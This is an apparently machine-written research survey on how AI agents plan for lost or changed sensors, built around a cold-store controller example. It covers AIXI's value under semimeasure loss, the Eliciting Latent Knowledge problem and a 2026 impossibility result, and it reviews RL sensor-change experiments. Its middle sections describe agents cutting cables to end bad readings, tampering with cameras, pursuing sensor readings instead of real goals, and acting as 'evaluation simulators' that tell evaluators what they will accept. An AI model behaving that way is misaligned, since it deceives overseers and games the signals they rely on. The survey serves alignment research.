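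The reward of 0 for death is not a design choice but a result of the value formula, which adds up only the rewards the agent receives. If all rewards are positive, death is the worst outcome, and an agent that knows its environment will never take an action that is certain to kill it. If all rewards are negative, death is the best outcome, and the agent will take such an action whenever it can. This dependence on sign is odd, because adding the same number to every reward normally doesn't change what an agent does.

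An example in Wyeth and Hutter's *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* illustrates the effect. A safe action always gives a reward of 1. A perilous action gives a reward of 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward at step *t* is weighted by 2⁻ᵗ. Always taking the safe action is worth 1 and always taking the perilous one is worth 2/3, so the agent plays safe. Subtracting 3 from both rewards makes them −2 and −1. The safe policy is then worth −2 and the perilous one −1/3, because an early death spares the agent most of the negative rewards. Subtracting any number greater than ½ changes the agent's choice, even though both rewards stay positive as long as the number is less than 1. The theorem about positive rewards therefore rules out the agent choosing certain death, but it doesn't stop the agent from choosing to risk death.

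The owner of the cold store could run into this by accident by scoring good readings 0 and bad ones −1, which looks equivalent to scoring them 1 and 0. If the agent could permanently end its readings by cutting a cable, it would then have a reason to do so whenever it expected even one more bad reading. Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards might serve as a safety device, since an agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent is also dangerous, and that it would be hard to give it a fairly safe way to end itself.

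### What survivors learn

An agent that has to learn its environment comes to underestimate the risk of losing its readings. Suppose each step carries a 10% risk of ending the readings for good. The agent starts by giving equal weight to this hypothesis and to one that predicts the same readings without the risk. Each reading it receives was certain to arrive under the risk-free hypothesis, but only 90% likely under the risky one. After 20 readings, the agent gives the risky hypothesis a probability of 0.11 and puts the chance of losing its readings at the next step at 1.1%, although the true chance is still 10%.

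Martin and colleagues prove that whenever AIXI survives a risk, its weight on the true environment falls relative to its weight on the version without the risk. Only the agent's death could be evidence for the risk, and the agent cannot learn from that. Martin and colleagues also prove that AIXI's estimate of the risk tends to zero over time. This limit means little at a steady 10% risk per step, since only 12% of agents would reach even 20 readings. But the estimate is already badly wrong by then, and an agent that relied on it would do too little to protect its cable.

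The effect occurs only if the agent takes the risk. In another of their examples, the agent can choose between an action that is always safe and jumping off a cliff. It never jumps, so it gathers no misleading evidence and can go on believing that a jump would kill it. Similarly, if cutting the cable is the only way to end the readings, an agent that never cuts it has no reason to conclude that cutting it is harmless.

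### The loss as ignorance

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, published in December 2025, removes the accidental zero by defining utility functions that also cover histories that end. The semimeasure's loss at *x* is the probability that the history ends with *x*. In the earlier numerical example, 5% of histories end after the readings 1, 1. The designer chooses the utility of each history that ends early, and the agent maximises expected utility over all histories, finite and infinite.

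Wyeth and Hutter require the utility function to be continuous, because otherwise there may be no best policy. If a history ends very late, its utility must therefore be almost the same as if it had never ended. An owner can penalise a loss of readings next week, but she cannot subtract the same fixed amount no matter how late the loss occurs. She also cannot use the long-run share of good readings over an endless life, since that depends entirely on the distant future. She needs to score readings over a fixed period or use a discounted score.

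Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the loss tends to match the agent's chance of dying. A program may stop printing only because it has no more predictions. If so, the missing 0.1 represents ignorance, and the agent should consider every way of dividing it among the possible readings. The probability that the next reading is a 1 could then be anything from 0.6 to 0.7. The set of all probability distributions that fit the semimeasure in this way is called a credal set.

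To get a single value out of such a set, they use the Choquet integral. For a utility function *u* with no negative values, it is

∮ *u* dν = integral from 0 to ∞ of ν(*u* ≥ *b*) d*b*

where ν(*u* ≥ *b*) is the weight that the semimeasure guarantees to histories worth at least *b*. For a bounded utility function, the result equals the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the credal set gives. In other words, the agent assumes that the missing probability goes to the worst possible continuation.

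The table applies these ideas to an agent with one reading left. The agent can wait for the reading, with the probabilities above, or mute the sensor so that no reading comes.

| Treatment of the missing probability | Wait (good 1, bad 0) | Mute (good 1, bad 0) | Wait (good 0, bad −1) | Mute (good 0, bad −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, worth 0 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Ignorance, worst case | 0.6 | 0 | −0.4 | −1 |
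| Normalisation | 0.67 | none | −0.33 | none |

If death is worth 0, the agent waits under the first scoring scheme and mutes the sensor under the second. In the worst-case calculation, subtracting 1 from every utility lowers the value of both plans by 1, so the agent waits under both schemes. An agent that uses this calculation never gains by muting its sensor whenever utility depends only on the readings, because muting is valued as the worst readings that could have followed. Normalisation leaves the value of muting undefined, since no probability remains to rescale.

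Wyeth and Hutter prove that AIXI's usual value function is a special case of the Choquet integral. The two give the same value if all rewards are at least 0 and 0 is a possible reward, because the worst continuation is then an endless run of zeros, which has the same value as death.

The match no longer holds when 0 is not a possible reward, as in the example with the perilous action. The lowest reward there is 1, so the agent's worst case is a reward of 1 at every step, which is what the safe action gives. Because this worst case doesn't include the end of rewards, the perilous policy is now worth 4/3 instead of 2/3, and the agent chooses it.

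The Choquet integral also cannot reproduce every utility function on histories that stop, because it always gives an ending the utility of the worst outcome that could have followed. For example, an owner might prefer that the controller shut down and hand over to a backup rather than carry on through a run of bad readings. She can express this by giving the early ending a high utility, but no Choquet integral of a utility function on endless histories will match it.

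In return, Choquet values are often easier to compute. Under suitable conditions, a program can approximate them from below with ever better estimates. This is not generally possible under the death interpretation if some rewards are negative. But this advantage does not improve the best known method for approximating AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter also concede that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism, and suggest that there may be a principled way to normalise instead.

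### When the sensors fall silent

This work establishes how an agent can plan for the possibility that its sensor readings will end permanently. The designer can assign a value to that outcome or let the agent assume the worst, and either is better than leaving the value at zero by default. The theory doesn't determine which value is right.

It also does not describe what the agent should do after the last reading. The formal agent stops acting when its percepts stop, but the cold store's controller may not, because its clock may still trigger a decision every hour after the cable has broken, and the compressor still responds. If the program receives "no reading" each hour, the interaction continues and there is no semimeasure loss. The agent then has to work out how to cool a store it can no longer observe.

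The interaction also continues when only some of the sensors fail. Suppose the door sensor sends nothing on one step in ten while the sensor in the middle keeps working. After 200 steps, the agent has seen about 20 gaps. It can estimate how often they occur and notice whether they come with frost, whereas an agent that risks losing all its readings never has a failure in its records to learn from. The owner still has to decide how much a good reading from the middle is worth when the door's is missing. The owner can't get this value from either interpretation of semimeasure loss, because the probabilities of the possible pairs, including those with a gap, still add up to 1.

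## Trained agents and changed sensors: theory and experiments, 2021 to 2026

In the cases discussed so far, someone wrote down the agent's utility function. Designers of learning agents more often supply rewards during training, and the agent ends up with whatever goal the training produces.

Suppose the owner of the cold store trains a controller this way, with a reward of 1 for each hour in the band and an in-band sensor that always works during training. As with Armstrong's doubled detector features, the training is equally consistent with a goal of cold food and a goal of readings of 1, because the two conditions hold in exactly the same hours. Hibbard's model-based utility functions avoid this ambiguity only if the designer can specify which part of the agent's model utility should depend on.

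### Eliciting latent knowledge

In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published a problem with the same structure. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers a model that learns to predict what cameras and other sensors will show. GreaterWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* quotes their worry that a planner using this model could choose actions that tamper with the cameras to show happy people, whatever is really happening. The model might represent the tampering internally, so the problem is how to train it to report this information. A "direct translator" would do so, while a "human simulator" would report what a person would conclude from the same limited evidence. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains that removing every mistake from the training answers doesn't help, because both strategies then earn the same reward.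 ARC saw the core difficulty as mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's, which is close to de Blanc's problem. With a direct translator, the cold store's owner could ask the controller how warm the store was, whatever instrument it was using.

### The impossibility result

Friedl, Ward and colleagues stated the problem precisely using causal influence diagrams in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (June 2026). These diagrams have nodes for chance variables, the agent's decisions and its utility. An arrow from one chance variable to another means the first directly influences the second, and an arrow into a decision shows what the agent can see when it decides. A change in the environment, such as a hotter climate or a broken instrument, replaces the probabilities attached to some variables.

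Their main example is a weather reporter that receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine influences the measurements, but no instrument records it. The developers cannot see it either, so their feedback cannot depend on it directly, and the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to utility.

Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a rule that gives a policy for every possible change in the environment. The agent is "robustly capable" if each of those policies maximises expected utility in the changed environment. In their example, the reporter learns that its anemometer has jammed and now always shows "no wind". If the developers check answers against a different weather station, a robustly capable agent will ignore the anemometer and infer the wind from its other measurements. If those make wind 70% likely, it will answer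 "windy".

After the anemometer jams, "no wind" can be marked wrong only because the developers check answers against the second station. If they checked against the agent's own weather report, "no wind" would always be right, and a robustly capable agent would say it. Both checks reward the same answers until the jam. Knowing that an agent is capable therefore doesn't tell us which answer it will give afterward, because the definition takes its goal as given.

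An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the agent considers most probable. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, truthful and honest answers are the same for a sufficiently capable agent that sees enough to determine the answer. Rewarding true answers may still fail to make the agent honest, because the reward depends on what an evaluator believes is true.

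If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent becomes an "evaluation simulator", which gives the answer the evaluator will accept. Suppose a cold store's owner grades an agent's answers about whether the store is in its temperature band by looking at a sensor display. The display freezes at "in band" on humid nights, although the store is out of the band on 60% of them. If the agent can measure humidity but has no other evidence about the temperature, its honest answer on a humid night is "out of band", which never earns a reward. Random errors do less harm. If the store is in the band with probability 0.8 and the display is wrong at random 10% of the time, it shows "in band" with probability 0.74, so the honest answer is still the one most likely to earn a reward.

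In the second case, the evaluator is always right in training but would make mistakes in some other environment. The training data then fit two utility functions:

*U* = 1 if the answer is the most probable truth, given what the agent sees, and 0 otherwise

*Ũ* = 1 if the answer matches the evaluator's verdict, and 0 otherwise

An agent that maximises *Ũ* does perfectly in training and then repeats the evaluator's mistakes outside it. A training method that favours no agent over another when both are robustly capable in training may produce either this agent or an honest one, so it cannot guarantee honesty.

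This follows from a lemma about goals in general. Suppose two utility functions favour the same policies in every training environment, but in some other environment every policy that is best by the second is very bad by the first. An indifferent training method may then produce an agent that pursues the second. In the cold store, the first utility function is the share of time in the band and the second is the share of readings equal to 1. The two agree while the in-band sensor is accurate. With the thermometer, an agent that maximises readings of 1 holds the store at 1 °C, so the lemma applies.

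It does not cover a sensor stuck at 1, because all policies then tie on readings, including the one that keeps the food cold.

### What the theorem assumes

The proof is short because it assumes that the training method is indifferent, meaning that it may output any agent that does well in training. If an undesirable agent does well in training, the method may output that agent. Friedl and colleagues count a method as indifferent if, "for all the developers know", it could produce either a desirable or an undesirable agent. Real training algorithms favour some solutions over others, and the theorem would not apply if a designer could show that her algorithm favours honest agents. The result also gives no estimate of how often training would go wrong.

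It covers methods that judge an agent only by its behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods, which examine a system's internal workings, to provide feedback. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a different approach for language models. It conditions the model on the evaluator's quality, which varies during training, and at deployment asks for the answer that an ideal evaluator would approve. In the cold store, this would be like labelling each training day with the number of thermometers the owner could consult, then asking for the answer she would accept if she had one on every shelf. An agent that treats an ideal evaluator just like the best one it met in training also fits the training data, so the method works only if training happens to favour generalising beyond that evaluator to the ideal one. The paper cites evidence that models often have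 relevant knowledge before they reliably express it, which makes the method more plausible but doesn't show which generalisation a model will learn.

A designer can also remove some of the ambiguity by training the agent in situations where the sensor is wrong. The owner could jam the sensor on some days and base the reward on a handheld thermometer. An agent that cares only about the sensor's readings would then lose reward, but one that cares about the handheld thermometer's readings would not. The theorem applies to the second agent as long as the handheld thermometer could be wrong somewhere outside training.

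Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, which excludes ontological crises. Some of their results, including the one about predictable mistakes, require that the agent's answers affect only its utility, so the weather reporter, for example, cannot jam its own anemometer. A controller that heats or cools a store violates this assumption, but the lemma doesn't depend on it.

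The theorems apply less well to added sensors than to broken ones because they concern an agent in a single diagram. A jammed anemometer changes a probability within that diagram, while a new instrument adds an arrow into the agent's decision. Friedl and colleagues use such an arrow to represent the telescope that let Johann Galle see Neptune in 1846. The theorems don't establish what the agent's goal becomes when an arrow is added.

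### Losing sensors and adding them

Experimenters have changed agents' sensors in many ways, but in most of these experiments a simulator computes the reward from the true state of the world. These experiments measure how well the agent still performs its task.

Krishna, Hu and Jayaraman (2025), in *The Value of Sensory Information to a Robot*, withheld observations from trained agents in seven simulated tasks, such as catching a ball in a cup, threading a needle and pushing a T-shaped block into place. Their agents plan several actions at a time, so an agent can keep following its last plan while it receives nothing. They define the value of sensing over the next *h* steps, starting from state *x*, as

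V(*x*, *h*) = E[reward with an observation at every step] − E[reward with no observations for *h* steps, then normal sensing]

Most agents did about as well when they observed only every fifth step. In the three tasks that involved placing or threading objects with a robot arm, a single observation at the start was nearly enough. In one attempt to catch the ball, the observation at step 20 was the last that mattered, because from then on the ball was certain to land in the cup.

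This is easier in the simulators than in most real settings because the simulators are deterministic. An agent with a perfect model of one could predict everything it would have seen. Krishna and colleagues tested this explanation in an 11 × 11 grid divided into four rooms. An optimal agent lost nothing by observing only once when every move worked, but its loss grew as random move failures became more frequent.

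Krishna and colleagues compared the same agents at three stages of training on two tasks, spinning a wheel and pushing a block. With fewer observations, fully trained agents lost a smaller share of their own normal score than beginners did. Krishna and colleagues caution that a beginner has less to lose, since on the block task with full sensing it scored 25.62, while the fully trained agent scored 66.59. They therefore also measured every agent against the fully trained agent's normal score, and the fully trained agent still did best. But on that scale, the beginner on the block task is 62% down even with full sensing, so this comparison partly reflects the fully trained agent's greater skill at the task.

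A well-trained controller for the cold store might similarly get through a short gap in readings by predicting the temperature. A stuck sensor is harder to handle because it keeps sending plausible readings, whereas Krishna and colleagues' agents received no observations for a while. Even ordinary measurement error made it harder to cope with fewer observations. An agent that had to swing up and balance a pole using positions estimated from camera images lost performance whenever it observed less often, while one with exact positions could manage with a tenth of the observations.

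Krishna and colleagues also withheld a single sensor, the depth camera of a simulated four-legged robot that had to climb onto a crate. With crates over 20 cm high, the robot needed up-to-date depth images just before the climb, but no longer needed them after it had a foot on the crate. With crates under 15 cm, it could succeed without them. Its designers had foreseen this loss and trained it to work with out-of-date images.

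Adding sensors does not always improve a trained agent's performance. Hamilton, Dunlap and Hobbs (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Observation Space Design Choices*, trained agents to fly a small spacecraft around another and inspect 99 points on the second craft's surface. Every agent received its own position and velocity. Three optional sensors gave the angle of the sun, the direction of the nearest cluster of uninspected points, and the number of points inspected so far. The researchers trained ten agents with each of the eight possible combinations of these sensors. The figures below average the middle half of the results, and an attempt counts as a success only if the agent inspects all 99 points.

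| Optional sensors | Reward | Points inspected | Success rate | Fuel use (m/s of velocity change) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.00 | 98.7 | 0.83 | 13.6 |
| All three | 8.98 | 96.8 | 0.48 | 5.2 |
| Sun angle and uninspected points | 9.32 | 98.3 | 0.71 | 3.2 |
| Count only | 3.26 | 90.1 | 0.04 | 56.3 |

Agents with all three sensors earned more reward than agents with none but succeeded less often. Hamilton and colleagues explain that the agents without sensors inspected more points but used a lot of fuel to do so. The reward function adds 0.1 for each new point and, in the final evaluation, deducts 0.1 for each metre per second of velocity change, which reflects fuel use. The agents with all three sensors missed two more points on average, which lowered their reward by about 0.2, but their deduction for fuel was about 0.84 smaller. They could succeed less often and still earn more because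 missing only the last point makes a run a failure but lowers its reward by just 0.1.

The count sensor did the most harm. Agents with only the other two sensors succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 48% for agents with all three. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that the count sensor hinders learning. Changing the coordinates in which the agents received their information made little difference, because a network can easily learn to convert one set of coordinates into the other.

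Hamilton and colleagues trained each agent from scratch with the sensors it would use. Their results can help a designer choose sensors before training, but they don't show what a trained agent does when an engineer gives it a new sensor.

### Changing the sensor but not the reward

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, explicitly separate a change in the sensor from a change in the reward. They write the probability of one step of interaction as a product:

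P(*x*) · P(*o* | *x*) · P(*a* | *x*, *o*) · P(*x*′ | *x*, *a*) · P(*r* | *x*, *a*, *x*′)

Here *x* is the state, *o* the observation, *a* the action, *x*′ the next state and *r* the reward. The second factor, the observation mechanism, is the sensor map with noise. The last factor, the reward mechanism, depends on what happens in the world and not on *o*, so a new sensor cannot change the reward for a given course of events. If the cold store's controller were rewarded for readings of 1, a new thermometer would change both mechanisms.

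Wibowo and colleagues also describe a sensor change that an agent could miss. An agent starts on the left with probability 0.7, and its camera correctly shows which side it is on. Later, it starts on the left with probability 0.3, but somebody has mirrored the camera, so it still sees "left" 70% of the time. It can discover the change only when it moves and the image moves the wrong way.

They tested both kinds of change in a 30 × 30 grid where an agent had to reach a target while avoiding ten obstacles. After 250 of 400 training episodes, they shifted the agent's view by one cell in each direction or changed the rewards, and the agents went on learning. The table gives success rates for three standard learning algorithms, averaged over five runs.

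| Algorithm | Before the change | After the sensor change: average, final | After the reward change: average, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0.96 | 0.44, 0.61 | 0.75, 0.68 |
| A2C | 0.81 | 0.56, 0.65 | 0.63, 0.61 |
| PPO | 0.73 | 0.76, 0.90 | 0.68, 0.62 |

The shifted view reduced DQN's performance the most. DQN learns from stored experience, so it may have kept learning from observations made before the shift. PPO's success rate was already rising before the shift and continued to rise afterward, but it would have been slightly higher without the change.

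After the reward change, a lower success rate can be a sign of correct adaptation. The new rewards raised the penalty for each move from 0.0001 to 0.1 and cut the reward for reaching the target from 10 to 1, so the penalties on a route of more than ten moves now exceed the reward. If standing still carries no penalty, an agent that adapts perfectly should ignore distant targets, and its success rate should fall. Shifting the agent's view gives it no such reason to stop trying, so a lower success rate after that change does indicate lost competence.

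Wibowo and colleagues also compiled results from other benchmarks. One agent that controlled a robot hand succeeded about 86% of the time in training, 60% after the largest changes in colour and 16% after the largest changes in camera position and angle. In a simulated running task, random noise in the observations cut PPO's score from 5,751 to 901, while noise of the same nominal size in its actions cut it to 3,790, though the two disturbances may not be equally severe. None of the eleven studies that Wibowo and colleagues chose to illustrate their taxonomy tested a change in the observation mechanism.

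### Policies that see only rewards

A designer can avoid the problem of unfamiliar observations by withholding observations from the agent. In *Reward as Observation* (October 2026), Byrd, Blevins and colleagues trained policies whose only inputs were past rewards and actions. If the reward rises as the agent approaches a target, the agent can locate the target by trying a few moves and seeing how the reward changes. During training, an expert with access to ordinary observations supplied examples of good actions.

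These policies achieved 95% of the performance of policies with full information when moving a point to a target, 66% when balancing a pole and 70% when driving a car. They do worse when they have to infer more from a single number. As the number of dimensions in the first task increased from one to six, the policy's score fell from 99% of the maximum to 57%.

Byrd and colleagues' driving policy never sees observations, so changing them cannot confuse it. It transferred without retraining from a flat, overhead version of the track to a three-dimensional one, and then steered a simulated robot through scans of two real buildings. But the reward must still be available after the change and remain informative throughout the task. In the buildings, the simulator computed the reward from the robot's position relative to a series of waypoints, and a real robot would need some other instrument to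 find that position.

With this method, the agent therefore still depends on whatever produces the reward. If the cold store's new equipment rewards the right temperature, the policy can work as before. If it still rewards readings of 1, the policy will aim for 1 °C. The old in-band signal would also be a poor reward, because it is 0 at both 5 °C and 30 °C and so doesn't indicate which way to change the temperature.

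Byrd and colleagues did test one case where the policy had no access to the reward. They trained a network on 100,000 samples to estimate the reward for pole balancing from images. With these estimates the policy scored 736, compared with 836 when it received the true reward. A standard policy that relied on an estimate of the full state scored 189, no better than acting at random. So an owner might not need to know how a new instrument encodes temperature if she could label enough of its readings as good or bad, though the labels would have to come from some other source.

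### An experiment that would test the goal

An agent that performs badly after a sensor change may have misunderstood the world, or it may understand the world and be pursuing the sensor readings. Its score alone doesn't show which, because a controller whose goal is to keep food cold can also end up holding the store at 1 °C if it doesn't know the thermometer has changed.

An experiment on goals would need to control what the agent believes. First, the agent would learn how both instruments work from recordings without rewards. The recordings would show which instrument was in use and include readings from a separate reference thermometer. Next, the agent would learn its task with the in-band sensor alone, earning rewards that fit both goals equally well. The experimenter would then stop all learning so that later rewards could not teach the agent a new goal. After that, she would install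 the thermometer and tell the agent she had done so. Finally, she would use the agent's planning model to predict the reference thermometer's readings.

| Agent | Predicted reference reading | Temperature it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Wants time in the band and understands the change | 3 °C | 3 °C |
| Wants readings of 1 and understands the change | 1 °C | 1 °C |
| Has either goal but thinks the old sensor is still there | 2 to 4 °C | 1 °C |

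Only the second result is evidence of a goal about readings. To check that the test works, the experimenter could train two more agents, one rewarded for readings of 1 even when the sensor is wrong, and the other rewarded according to the true temperature.

She would need agents that plan with a learned model, as some of Krishna and colleagues' agents do. A policy that turns each observation directly into an action may have no goal that carries over to a reading of 3, and might respond to it arbitrarily. She would also need many training runs, because the impossibility theorem shows that either goal could emerge but doesn't show how often each would. Hamilton and colleagues found that agents with the same sensors could learn very different flight paths depending on the random seed, even though they inspected every point and used similar amounts of fuel.

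A result for the thermometer would not show how the same agent would treat a second sensor by the door. To test that, the experimenter would first have to decide how the agent should score a good reading from the middle sensor together with a bad one from the door sensor.
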